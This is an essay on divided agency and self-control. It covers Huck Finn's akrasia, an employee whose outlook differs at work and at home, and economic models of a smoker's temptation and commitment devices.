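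One person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, your wish causes the neighbour to want a closer look, but it isn't the neighbour's reason for wanting one. Davidson argues that we can understand the same thing within one person only if the mind has partly separate divisions. Beliefs and desires support one another as reasons within a division, but a mental state in one division can also have effects in another without giving reasons for them.

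The divisions in a person don't have to be agents, and they can share most of their contents. One of Huck's might include his affection for Jim and his memories of their journey, and the other his beliefs about stealing and hell, while both include everything he knows about the river. The skill behind the smallpox lie could belong to Huck as a whole, even if his reason for lying belonged to only one division. So akrasia is evidence of some division in a person, but it doesn't prove that the person contains sub-agents.

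### Good reasons that Huck doesn't recognise

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, argues that Huck may deserve credit for saving Jim. In her view, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Wanting to do the right thing isn't enough. She imagines an extremist named Ron who wants to kill a woman named Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he believes it is wrong to kill Jews. Ron acts rightly and from a sense of duty, but he deserves no praise because he would see nothing wrong in killing her if she weren't Jewish.

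Arpaly thinks that if a person can act from duty and miss the real moral reasons, a person can also respond to those reasons without knowing they are moral. Jim speaks the way Huck does and shares many of his superstitions. During their journey, Huck comes to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never thinks this through, and he surprises himself by apologising to him. If this is why Huck can't turn Jim in, he acts for a good reason that he mistakes for weakness. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia. Her everyday example is a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates.

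Frankfurt and Watson each look for the part of a person that counts as the real self. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, reject this approach. They hold that people deserve more credit for an action the deeper its motives are and the less those motives conflict with their other deep beliefs and desires. On this view, Huck could deserve credit for his loyalty even if his reflective judgement is against it.

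In a later article also called *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes two good people, Diana and Deirdre. A clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana cares about doing whatever is right, so she starts doing it. Deirdre cares directly about things like other people's welfare and freedom, so she keeps refusing, even though she now thinks her refusal is wrong. Diana could have a single fixed goal, to do what morality requires, and whoever shapes her beliefs about morality could still change how she acts. Arpaly argues that at most one of these motives can earn credit. If Diana's does, then an honest moral mistake should excuse her when she acts wrongly, and by the same logic Huck should get no credit, because he honestly believes he is doing wrong.

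The novel's final chapters give reason to doubt Arpaly's reading of Huck, as Clarke (2020) points out in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*. Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns Jim's rescue into a three-week game. The boys hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick trick works. He later decides that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and leaves Huck's beliefs about other black people unchanged. Clarke suggests that in chapter 16 Huck had only sensed that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. That would explain the lie just as well, but Huck would not deserve praise for it by Arpaly's standard.

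Arpaly replies that a person with the motives she describes would deserve credit whether or not Huck is that person. Holton doubts that there are many such people, because someone who consistently treats a friend as an equal has good evidence that there is something right about doing so, and most people are eager to think well of what they do. But he rejects Zoë Johnson King's argument that such cases are impossible. She argues that if Huck has no idea he is doing something good, he does it only by accident. Cyclists, however, start a turn by briefly steering the other way, and although most of them don't know they do this, they don't do it by accident. Holton himself thinks Huck doesn't act against his best judgement, because by the time he lies he no longer has a settled one.

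### When the part in charge is wrong

Huck treats his conscience as having the right to rule him, and he blames himself when he disobeys it. Plato could answer that Huck's conscience isn't really reason, because reason knows what is good for the whole soul. But Huck can't tell the difference, since a badly trained conscience can feel just as authoritative as a sound one. With more self-control, he would have obeyed his conscience and sent Jim back to slavery, so putting one part in charge doesn't make its decisions right.

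Bennett also discusses a much worse case, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Himmler praised his men for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows", and Bennett infers that Himmler had human sympathies and overruled them in the name of duty. Holton disputes this. In the same speech, Himmler said that decency was owed only to people "of our own blood", and Holton finds no evidence of sympathy for his victims. If Holton is right, Himmler is closer to Edwards than to Huck, because no opposing part of him could have held him back.

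Putting sympathy in charge would not be safe either. When Jim talks of stealing his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, and Clarke argues that Huck's morality has shaped his sympathies from the start. Bennett thinks people need principles for when their feelings fail them. He proposes that principles should guide action but stay open to pressure from sympathy. The poet Wilfred Owen was an enthusiastic soldier until what he saw in the First World War made him reject the idea that it is sweet and right to die for one's country. But Bennett believes the Allies were right to fight the Second World War, and that a soldier in it should not have let its horrors make him a pacifist.

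A person who follows this advice can't have a fixed ranking of outcomes, at least as far as their moral principles go. Clarke would add that feelings alone won't correct a principle, and that the person also has to think about it. Bennett says Huck could not conceive of any morality but the one he had learned. But Huck knew about free states and abolitionists, and he disapproved of selling family members separately, so he could have asked whether the abolitionists were right. Clarke thinks Huck didn't ask because he had decided on the raft to stop thinking about morality.

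Many philosophers hold that acting against one's own judgement is irrational even when the judgement is wrong. Davidson says it violates the principle of continence, however well things turn out. John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), says that rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. They can meet this requirement by changing either the intention or the belief. On this view, Huck's failing was to save Jim while still believing that he shouldn't, and he could have been more rational by saving Jim and giving up his belief in slavery.

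In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly describes Emily, who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and miserable in response to real evidence that the programme is wrong for her. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself irrational. Arpaly thinks staying would have been less rational. But in a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, Arpaly says that acting against one's judgement in such cases makes a person "only trivially" irrational, which still allows that it is a small failing. Much of the dispute is therefore about how serious the failing is.

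Arpaly's opponents can also point out that nobody can follow the advice to ignore their best judgement whenever it is mistaken, because people don't believe their current judgements are mistaken. Arpaly can accept this, since she is assessing what people do and not giving them a rule to follow. But then her theory could not have helped Huck decide what to tell the men looking for runaways.

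## An employee with one outlook at work and another at home: must an agent be unified?

Huck felt torn in the canoe. Other people are divided without feeling torn, because their outlook changes with their surroundings. Sebo's *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism* describes an employee who thinks at work that she should accept a promotion to advance her career, but thinks at home that she should accept a demotion to have more time with her family.

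Sebo separates conflict at one time from conflict across situations. In the first kind, someone believes their affair will ruin their marriage and wants to save the marriage, but has no plan to end the affair. In the second, someone wants the affair when they are with friends but not when they are with their family. The employee's conflict is of the second kind.

He also distinguishes roles, personas and personalities, which people often confuse when they talk about a "work self". A role is a set of responsibilities, a persona is the way someone presents themselves, and a personality is what they actually believe, want and tend to do. A spy who poses as a loyal American at the office to steal secrets for Russia has a special persona for work, but he may have the same aims there as anywhere else. Only a difference in personality makes a person divided. The three are still connected, because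 people tend to adopt a persona to suit a role, and their personality then comes to match it.

Suppose the employee ranks the promotion first, her current job second and the demotion last when she is at work, and reverses that ranking at home. No fixed ranking of the three jobs fits both. Counting where she signs the form as part of the outcome wouldn't help, since she doesn't care about that in either place. She is also easy to exploit. If she would pay $20 at the office to switch to the promotion and $20 at home to switch to the demotion, she could lose $40 a day and end each day in the job she started it in. An employer could also get her to take the promotion just by asking her at the office.

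### Policies that speak for the person

Many philosophers think people should be as unified as they can. Derek Parfit wrote that he did not want his life to be "very episodic, with continual fluctuations of my desires and concerns". Sebo lists the disadvantages of being divided. The employee may never settle on a job. She may decide to keep her current one and then take the promotion anyway, because she wants it so strongly at the office. If she keeps her current job, she may do it half-heartedly, wishing for the promotion all day and the demotion all evening. And if she believes at work that her career will make her happiest and at home that her family will, at least one of those beliefs is false.

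Michael Bratman has worked out in detail how a person could be unified over time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Someone who plans to earn a law degree can choose courses later, but already has a reason to turn down a job in another city. Plans are also stable, in that people don't reconsider them without some special reason. A policy is a plan for a whole class of situations, such as having only one glass of wine at dinner.

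Some policies are about how to deliberate. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) gives the example of a hiring committee that decides in advance to give great weight to a candidate's research area, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore rank. The employee could likewise decide to give time with her children twice the weight of her career until they are older. She might still feel just as ambitious at the office, but she would already have settled how much her ambition should count.

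Bratman (2005) argues in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* that policies like this establish where a person stands. He draws on the view, which goes back to John Locke, that psychological connections such as memories and intentions make someone the same person over time. A policy about what to count as a reason connects a person's decisions across many years, so it has a better claim to represent them than a passing desire does. It needs no further desire to endorse it, which avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt. But it must not conflict with another of the person's policies of the same kind, so if the employee has one policy at work and an opposing one at home, neither represents where she stands.

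*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) applies the theory to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each time he acts on something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over time, because his later decision doesn't carry on from his earlier one. Someone who decides in the afternoon how to handle an evening interview, then fills in the details as the questions come, is acting "together" with their earlier self, much as two people do when they share a plan. The employee is not acting together with her earlier self if she accepts the promotion at noon and turns it down at night.

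Millgram doubts that policies speak for a person just because they hold the person together, since the police help hold a state together without speaking for it. He also describes a man who has spent his summers for years daydreaming about what he would do with a fortune, such as endowing a professorship. If the man became rich, he would probably act on the daydream out of inertia, but it is still only a fantasy. Children also pick up policies from parents, television and friends, and these may be inconsistent. To sort them out, a child would already need some way of telling which are their own.

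### Why a policy is not a utility function

If the employee gave numerical weights to everything she cares about and kept them for life, she would have a fixed goal, like the person choosing a flat. Bratman's theory requires much less.

People can revise their policies, and Bratman says sticking to a policy against one's present view of a particular case would usually be "policy worship". He makes an exception for some temptations. Halfway through dinner, someone with a one-glass rule may prefer a second glass to stopping, just this once. It can still be rational to stop if they know they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. This test wouldn't help the employee, because she would regret the promotion every evening at home and the demotion every day at the office.

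Policies also settle questions that a person's values leave open. A driver going from Palo Alto to San Francisco may have no reason to prefer one of two motorways, and has to pick one. The employee's values may not determine whether her children should count two or three times as much as her career. Sartre's young man has a deeper version of this problem, because he thinks his two duties cannot be compared. If he were merely indifferent, a slightly better posting with the Free French would decide it, but presumably it wouldn't. His preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them. His decision settles what he will do without making either option better than the other.

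Millgram worries that if someone adopts a policy only because they needed one, it may not feel like their own, just as a professor may follow a rule from a department meeting without believing in it.

Finally, some policies can't be expressed as weights. Suppose the employee won't accept any extra risk to her children's safety for the sake of her career, however small the risk and however good the job. Then no gamble between the promotion and an accident to a child is exactly as good as keeping her current job with the children safe. A gamble with any chance of the accident is worse, and one with no chance of it is just the promotion, which she prefers when at work. This violates the continuity axiom, so she has no utility function, even if she never changes her policy.

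### Fair terms instead of agreement

Sebo accepts that inner division has drawbacks, but he denies that people need a single set of values to govern themselves. Citizens of a free country disagree about how to live, but they still govern themselves if they commit to fair laws. He thinks the same is true within one person.

His main argument is utilitarian and follows John Stuart Mill's case for a free society. Having several personalities lets people carry out what Mill called experiments in living. A teenager who is outgoing with popular classmates and quiet with the outcasts can find out which way of life suits them. It also allows a division of labour, since the employee may do better at both work and family life if she can immerse herself in each. If she loses her job, she still has the other side of her life to fall back on. And someone who is cheerful at home and cynical at work will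 find it harder to take either view for granted.

Sebo calls it an open empirical question how unified a person should be, and doesn't claim that these benefits always outweigh the drawbacks. He says people should tolerate inner conflict while they find out. But someone has to judge the results of these experiments. He expects people to move towards ways of life that they think are good for them whichever situation they are in. If the employee thinks at the office that a month of late nights went well, and at home that it went badly, she has learned little from it. Some of the benefits also don't require division, because a person with a fixed goal can play several roles and change their manner to suit each.

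A person with a fixed goal might have reason to give it up. Someone who wants to maximise happiness may do the most good as a parent and a teacher, but she may be good at both only if she comes to care about her children and pupils for their own sake. She would then no longer be fully committed to maximising happiness in her daily life. Sebo accepts this, and says people should tolerate inner conflict even about whether utilitarianism is true.

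Sebo (2014) argues in *The Just Soul* that parts of a person can owe each other justice. He imagines a poet who rises early and a punk musician, Doug, who stays out until dawn. An evil scientist puts both minds into one new body, with the poet in control from six in the morning and Doug from six in the evening. The scientist later gives them shared memories and then many shared desires, and after a few weeks they start calling the whole person "I". Sebo thinks it never becomes acceptable for the poet to destroy Doug's possessions and threaten him until he gives in. The two still have different aims, depend on the same body, have roughly equal powers and can hurt each other. The philosopher John Rawls held that people in such circumstances need justice.

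The story is less convincing as a guide to the employee. The poet and Doug began as two people with separate lives, which may be why it seems wrong for one to bully the other, but the employee's family self never had a separate life to lose.

Sebo proposes that a person's personalities commit to fair terms, and that they manipulate, coerce or restrain one another only as far as necessary to enforce those terms. He suggests that a fair compromise for the employee might be to keep her current job. Her family self could then use force to stop her taking the promotion, but not to make her take the demotion. Likewise, someone who plans during the day to come home at midnight, but at the bar wants to stay until two, might settle on one o'clock.

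If the employee always keeps to these terms, a single ranking with her current job at the top predicts what she will do. It differs from her rankings at work and at home, though she might accept it in both places. But a halfway compromise isn't always fair. If the person going to the bar had planned to be home by ten, the halfway point would move from one o'clock to midnight, so a part could gain by making more extreme demands. Sebo wants to give each personality's interests equal consideration. As with the loyal and impartial parts, this requires a common scale that neither side's preferences provide. Some choices also have no good middle option, and he admits that a person torn between New York and Texas will have to favour one side.

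### A life in segments

Millgram rejects unity for a different reason. Giraffes evolved long necks to reach high branches, but humans adapt by learning, so one person can specialise in one niche after another. A niche is usually a social role with its own standards. An academic philosopher learns which journals and university rankings matter, but that knowledge is of little use if he becomes a party journalist. Millgram concludes that a life normally comes in segments. Policies of the kind Bratman describes guide a person within each segment, but usually no policy guides them from one segment to the next.

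Millgram gives the example of a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to accept his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making life choices, and to keep politics out of career decisions. His supervisor now tells him that things are bound to get better. If the professor drops his policies and flees, he isn't following any policy, because he never anticipated a situation like this. Yet he is clearly thinking for himself, and Millgram argues that Bratman's theory can't explain why the decision is the professor's own.

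Lumsden and Ulatowski's *One Self per Customer?* quotes Bratman's reply that people in this position would normally draw on "methodological policies", general policies about how to rethink their plans. Millgram answers that any policy with real content will fail to cover some situations. Each situation might have a good policy even if no single policy is good for all of them.

The professor's case is better evidence against lifelong policies than against lifelong goals. He may always have wanted to stay alive, protect his family and do philosophy, and later found that his policies no longer served those goals. If so, he is like the walker who leaves the umbrella at home because the forecast has changed.

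Millgram's examples of people who outlive their ideals are harder to reconcile with a fixed goal. A communist who concludes that communism's time has passed may be giving up something she wanted for its own sake. Her ideology probably didn't lead her to that conclusion, since most ideologies have ready-made answers to their critics. Millgram thinks that people often learn from feelings such as boredom and frustration that it is time to move on, and that someone who could never respond to those feelings would be worse off. Without independent evidence that the communist's real goal was always a meaningful life, explaining her change of mind that way is unconvincing, because the same kind of explanation can be made to fit anyone.

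The employee fits Millgram's picture less well, because she moves between her two outlooks every day. In a footnote he discusses someone similar, who has one policy at work, another at home, and a third policy of switching between them during the commute. This arrangement works because the office and the home are separate and the journey is routine. But it only settles which standards to use in each place, not which to use when the employee chooses a job, since that choice affects both.

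Lumsden and Ulatowski describe her better. They think an ordinary life contains several narrative threads, which run side by side for years. Each thread is a person's story about one part of their life, with its own memories, values and emotional tone. Someone can be a strict boss and a gentle parent, and switch between the two without noticing. No single life story has to join the threads. The person remembers at work that they have a family, blends the two outlooks when their spouse comes to an office party, and makes some plans that cover both, such as leaving home in time for work. Sometimes a person follows the wrong thread, as when a manager disciplines her children as if they were employees.

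This explains how the employee can get through an ordinary week, but not which job she should take. Lumsden and Ulatowski allow that a conflict between home and career can become a thread of its own. She might then have a standpoint from which to compare the jobs, but she would still need a way to weigh them.

### Who enforces the terms?

If the employee's two selves agree on fair terms, something still has to make her keep them. States appoint people to write, interpret and enforce their laws. Sebo says the selves within a person have to do this directly, because each makes many decisions for the whole person every day.

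*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* describes how the two selves might cooperate by forming a joint view of what "I" prefer, which represents a fair compromise between them. The family self might like to leave for work at ten, but leaves at nine because "I" care about work and family equally. Sebo calls the person as a whole an abstraction, and says that the self in control at the time acts. So this "I" is not a third self or a controlling part, and it can't enforce anything. Sebo grants that it may be rational for the work self to take the promotion if it wants the job more than it wants to cooperate and can prevent the family self from retaliating, though he adds that this would probably be selfish.

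The threat of retaliation can help enforce a bargain between the employee's work self and family self. Bratman objects to bargains between a person's earlier and later selves because the earlier self will be gone when the later one acts and can't respond if it cheats. That is less of a problem for the employee, whose work self is back at the office the next morning. If her family self keeps making her late for work, her work self can keep her at the office in the evening. But retaliation works better for small, repeated choices than for a promotion that she may accept once and be unable to undo.

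Her family self could also act in advance, for example by writing to her employer from home to decline the promotion. Sebo would permit this if the agreed terms were that she keep her current job. Bratman would call it self-management, not self-government. Ulysses successfully managed himself by having himself tied to the mast, but he was not governing himself while the sirens sang.

As long as the two selves agree on the terms, the one that enforces them is not a controlling part, because it doesn't simply get its own way. The family self, for example, is only allowed to hold the employee to her current job, which is its second choice. But the selves may disagree about what is fair. At the office she may think it would be fair to take the promotion and have Fridays off, while at home she thinks that only her current job is fair. The self in control when the offer arrives will then interpret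 the terms as well as enforce them, probably in its own favour, and the result would be much like taking turns.

To prevent this, she needs an idea of fairness that she holds both at work and at home, and that overrides what she wants in either place. Like a controlling part, it would prevail whenever her two selves disagreed. But it need not be another sub-agent with its own favourite job, just as a court's rule for counting votes is not an extra judge.

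This is more unity than Sebo's comparison with a tolerant society suggests. The employee's two outlooks can differ in their values about work and family, but they must share a commitment to the terms. Korsgaard could call that commitment part of the employee's constitution, and Bratman could call it a higher-level plan that persists while her particular decisions change. He would still say that she governs herself less well if she keeps changing her mind about the job. If Millgram is right, she may one day have to abandon the terms too, perhaps because a child falls seriously ill, without having agreed in advance on what should replace them.

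## A smoker who plans to stop: a planning self and an impulsive self

Unlike the employee, whose outlook changes with where she is, some people change their preferences as a temptation gets closer. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a smoker who destroys his cigarettes in disgust because he doesn't want his children to lose their father to lung cancer, then three hours later is out looking for an open shop to buy more.

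The smoker's conflict differs from an ordinary change of mood. Someone who expects to want to watch a late film will normally ask for a hotel room with a television. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes someone with the same expectation who asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra for it. This person is trying to defeat a later preference rather than satisfy it.

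### Why preferences reverse

Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when a person makes a plan and later wants to abandon it, although only the date has changed. This can happen because of the way people discount delayed rewards. Suppose the value of a reward is its amount divided by (1 + the number of days until it arrives). A smoker can have either the pleasure of a cigarette, a reward of 6 on day 10, or the benefit of having refused it, a reward of 10 on day 11.

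| Viewed from | 6 on day 10 | 10 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Day 9 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Day 10 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

The smoker plans to refuse the cigarette and still means to on day 9, but on day 10 she prefers to smoke. Her preference changes because she discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of each reward by one plus the delay in days. Ten days ahead, waiting an extra day for the larger reward hardly matters, because it only raises the divisor from 11 to 12. On day 10 it raises the divisor from 1 to 2, which halves the value of the larger reward.

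Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for every day of delay. In this example, a cigarette is worth 6 on day 10 and a larger reward is worth 10 on day 11. If the fraction is a half, the larger reward is worth only 5 on day 10, so the person prefers the cigarette. On day 0 both values are 1,024 times smaller, so the preference is the same. If the fraction is 0.9, the larger reward is worth 9 on day 10, and the person prefers it on every day. Someone who discounts exponentially may be very impatient, but the passing of time alone never changes which reward they prefer.

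The hyperbolic smoker always uses the same formula, but it ranks the same two outcomes differently on different days, so she doesn't have a fixed goal. Like the employee, she is open to a money pump. On day 0 she would pay a small fee to swap the smaller reward for the larger one, and on day 10 she would pay another to swap back.

Schelling doubts that discounting explains every case. The discount rate might have to be 100% an hour to explain why someone eats a rich dessert knowing they will hate themselves tomorrow. A person who resolves in December to run three miles every morning may just have forgotten how unpleasant running is, and may not be unusually far-sighted.

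### A planner and many doers

If the smoker can predict her change of mind, she can try to prevent it. The economist Robert Strotz pointed this out in 1955, in a model that treats a person as a series of selves with different preferences. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), a working paper that became a journal article in 1981, Shefrin and Thaler argue that Strotz left out the conflict a person can feel at a single moment. They model a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers.

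Each period has its own doer, which controls what the person consumes in that period, always prefers to consume more, and doesn't care about any other period. The planner consumes nothing, and ranks whole lives according to how satisfied each doer is. Since a lifetime's income is limited, the doers compete for it. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend everything at once.

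The planner has two ways to restrain the doers. It can impose a rule that limits what a doer can do, such as a ban on borrowing or a pension that pays out a set amount each year. Or it can leave the choice to the doer but make consuming less enjoyable, for example through guilt. Guilt makes the doer stop sooner, but it also reduces the pleasure of whatever the doer still consumes. The planner therefore adds guilt only until the loss to today's doer equals the gain to later ones. A smoker who keeps no cigarettes at home is using a rule, while one who lets herself smoke but feels terrible about it is experiencing the downside of guilt.

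Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank. An owner who handles loans personally may interview applicants as well as calculate a credit score, because interviews reveal things that a form doesn't. If the owner hires an equally skilled loan officer, relying on the score alone may be better, even though it is a cruder method, because the officer has different aims. The officer doesn't keep the profits and might be lazy or favour friends.

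The model explains some behaviour that would be puzzling in a person with a fixed goal. For many years, Americans put money into "Christmas clubs", savings schemes that paid no interest, even though they could have used an ordinary savings account. Students turned down government-subsidised loans at 3% that they could have put in the bank at a profit. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that these people were protecting their money from themselves.

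The planner's ranking can stay fixed for life, but it doesn't control what the person does. Shefrin and Thaler distinguish between the best life the planner could choose if the doers always obeyed and the best it can achieve given that they don't. The planner also resembles Plato's reason, because it has to consider the good of every doer. Like Plato, Shefrin and Thaler don't specify how much each doer's satisfaction should count.

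### One decision problem with a cost of self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2006) show in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* that a conflict of this kind can be equivalent to a single agent's decision. Their model has one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. All of them enjoy the same things in the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future.

In each period, the long-run self can first change what the short-run self wants, though doing so reduces the enjoyment of both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best. Since its response is predictable, the long-run self can work out how to get it to take any given action with the least loss of enjoyment. That loss is the action's self-control cost. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between the selves has the same solutions as a problem with one decision-maker, who maximises the discounted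 total of each period's enjoyment minus its self-control cost.

In the simplest version, the self-control cost is proportional to the immediate pleasure the person gives up. Suppose smoking a cigarette is worth 6 now, and refusing it is worth nothing now and 10 later, with no discounting. If the self-control cost is half the pleasure given up, refusing is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the smoker refuses. If the cost equals the full pleasure, refusing is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so she smokes.

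The second smoker might instead decide a day in advance whether to take cigarettes to a party. Today's short-run self doesn't care what happens tomorrow, so overruling it takes no self-control. Leaving the cigarettes at home is worth 10 and taking them is worth 6, so she leaves them. She would have smoked them if she had them at the party, even though her long-run self's ranking never changed. A person whose preferences reverse over time may therefore still have a stable ranking.

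Fudenberg and Levine apply the same idea to money. There is nothing to buy in a bank, so a person can calmly decide there how much cash to take to a nightclub. At the club, they spend all of it and need no willpower. This also explains why someone might immediately spend a small cash windfall at the club but save the same sum if it went into their bank account.

However, the single decision-maker in this model need not have a fixed ranking of outcomes. Experiments suggest that people resist temptation less well when their minds are busy, and Fudenberg and Levine take this as a reason to think that each extra bit of self-control is harder than the last. Suppose self-control lowers the smoker's payoff by the square of the pleasure forgone, divided by 12. The smoker at the party can also chew nicotine gum, which is worth 3 now and 6 later.

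| Choice | Value if only gum is on offer | Value if cigarettes are too |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 9.25 | 7 |
| Chew gum | 9 | 8.25 |
| Smoke | not available | 6 |

She refuses the gum when it is the only temptation but chews it when cigarettes are also available. No single ranking of the three outcomes can explain both choices. The same was true of the person whose gift to charity depended on what else they could have given.

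Fudenberg and Levine say that their model could equally well describe a single self containing two subsystems, so we can't determine from the mathematics whether the smoker contains two agents. The model shows that one calculation can predict what she does, which is only the first of the three senses in which a utility function might represent her.

### Wanting fewer options

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model temptation without a second self. In their example, a woman thinks in the morning that she would prefer a vegetarian lunch, but she knows she will crave a hamburger at midday. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that there is no hamburger on the menu.

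Gul and Pesendorfer give her preferences over menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later. Two functions determine the value of a menu. The first, *u*, ranks the options as she would if she could commit herself to one in advance. The second, *v*, measures how tempting each option is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over all the options in A. The option that maximises u + v is the one she will choose. The cost of self-control is the difference between the *v* of the most tempting option and the *v* of the one she chooses.

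The smoker's numbers fit this formula. Let *u* be 10 for refusing and 6 for smoking, and let *v* be 0 for refusing and 3 for smoking. If she can only refuse, the menu is worth 10. If she can do either, she refuses, but the menu is worth only 7 because she has to resist. If she can only smoke, it is worth 6. An agent without temptation would value the first two menus equally, since the best option is the same in both. If smoking had a *v* of 6, she would give in, and having both options would be no better than having to smoke.

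In this model, the smoker has one ranking that stays the same from morning to evening. It covers menus as well as outcomes, so it isn't a fixed goal as defined at the start of this subject. It could become one if "refusing with cigarettes on the table" and "refusing with none in the house" counted as different outcomes. Treating them as different seems fair by Baccelli and Mongin's test, because she prefers the second.

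The theory rules out some preferences, because it requires that a menu combining two others be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that this could fail if temptations add up. For example, a smoker who is also trying to drink less might find a room with both cigarettes and whisky worse than a room with only one of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the requirement excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

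It is harder to show that the smoker really has this fixed ranking. Gul and Pesendorfer also consider people who always give in, and find that they behave just as they would in Strotz's model, where preferences change over time. The two models differ on whether taking away the cigarettes is good for such a person. In Strotz's model it helps the earlier self and harms the later one, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's it simply makes the person better off. But this result depends on judging her welfare by her preferences when she chooses the menu, before the craving starts.

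### Bargaining with no one in charge

The psychiatrist George Ainslie sees the will as a bargaining situation rather than an organ, according to a review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In his account, interests that dominate at different times compete for control and partly cooperate, and no planner stands above the impulses.

Suppose the smoker will choose twelve times, once every ten days starting today, between a reward of 6 that day from smoking and a reward of 10 the next day from refusing. If she considers only the first choice, she prefers to smoke, because smoking is worth 6 to her now and refusing is worth 5. But she may see that choice as a precedent. If she smokes now, she expects to smoke on the other eleven occasions too, and if she refuses now, she expects to keep refusing. She then compares the two series of rewards. By the same hyperbolic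 formula, the twelve smaller rewards are together worth 7.73 to her today and the twelve larger ones 7.75, so she refuses.

Bundling works because the later choices are still far away, and from a distance she prefers the larger reward. Bundling wouldn't help someone who discounts exponentially. If they prefer the smaller reward in one pair, they prefer it by the same ratio in every pair, so adding the pairs together can't change their preference.

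The smoker's margin is very small. With only eleven choices, smoking would win by 7.67 to 7.66. She could get out of the bargain by deciding that tonight is a special occasion that doesn't set a precedent. If she smokes and then stops trusting herself, the next decision is no longer part of a series, and she is back to comparing 6 with 5.

There is also some doubt about why one cigarette should affect the others. Refusing today might only be evidence that she is the kind of person who will refuse later, in which case smoking today wouldn't cause her to smoke again. Shefrin and Thaler, who call Ainslie's method a private bet with oneself, suggest that restraint gets easier with practice and that a single lapse can break the habit of refusing. If they are right, today's choice changes what her later selves are likely to do.

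A utility function that ranks refusing above smoking predicts this smoker's behaviour as long as the bargain holds. But her consistency comes from how her choices depend on one another, not from a part of her that has this ranking and is in control. Whenever a cigarette is within reach, she would still prefer to smoke it if doing so didn't affect whether she smoked later ones.

Schelling is less hopeful about bargains between the two selves, because they are never present at the same time, so they can hardly negotiate, and they have no mediator. He reports a suggestion that each self might hire a lawyer to negotiate for it, though no court would enforce the agreement.

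### Smokers who put up their own money

If the smoker can't rely on such a bargain, she can make smoking more expensive. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a way to do this with a bank on Mindanao, in the Philippines. Marketers approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Smokers opened it with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and the bank encouraged them to add what they would have spent on cigarettes each week. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. A second group received cards with unpleasant pictures of the effects of smoking, and a control group received only basic information.

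Of the smokers offered the account, 11% signed up. On average they deposited 550 pesos over the six months, roughly a fifth of a month's income. People offered the account, including those who turned it down, were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the six-month test. But they knew the date in advance and could pass by not smoking for a few days, so Giné and colleagues tested both groups again at twelve months, with little warning and no deposits at stake. The group offered the account was still 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass. In the control group, between 8.9% and 14.7% passed. The ranges depend on how one counts people who refused the test or couldn't be found.

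The lasting effect suggests that the account did more than hold people back while their money was at risk. Some may have lost the craving they had been fighting. But 66% of those who signed up failed to quit and lost their deposits. They may have overestimated their willpower or thought that a serious attempt was worth the risk.

J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a later summary by an anti-poverty research centre, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the deposits. Bank staff visited many participants every week to collect money, and the visits may have pressured them to quit. The picture cards had no effect on quitting, and a year later fewer than half of the people who took one could remember it and say where it was. It is also relevant that Karlan ran a company offering commitment contracts online and Zinman advised it.

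Some people volunteered for the account's fine for smoking, which is evidence that they were divided. A person with a fixed ranking of health and smoking would have no reason to volunteer, because they would either quit without the fine or prefer to keep smoking. The fact that the account helped people quit isn't evidence of division, since a fine could influence someone with a fixed goal too. However, 89% of the smokers turned the fine down, and we can't tell from the experiment how many of them felt no conflict and how many didn't want to lose their money.

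### Which self should win?

Shefrin and Thaler note that it takes an extra assumption to say the smoker's far-sighted self should be in charge. They describe a man who prefers fish for dinner when he goes shopping at three o'clock, but always prefers meat by dinner time. He has no reason to buy fish just because he preferred it first. Binding one's later self makes sense only if the earlier preference is in some way the right one, as when a man knows that hunger and the smell of a restaurant kitchen always make him order more than he can eat.

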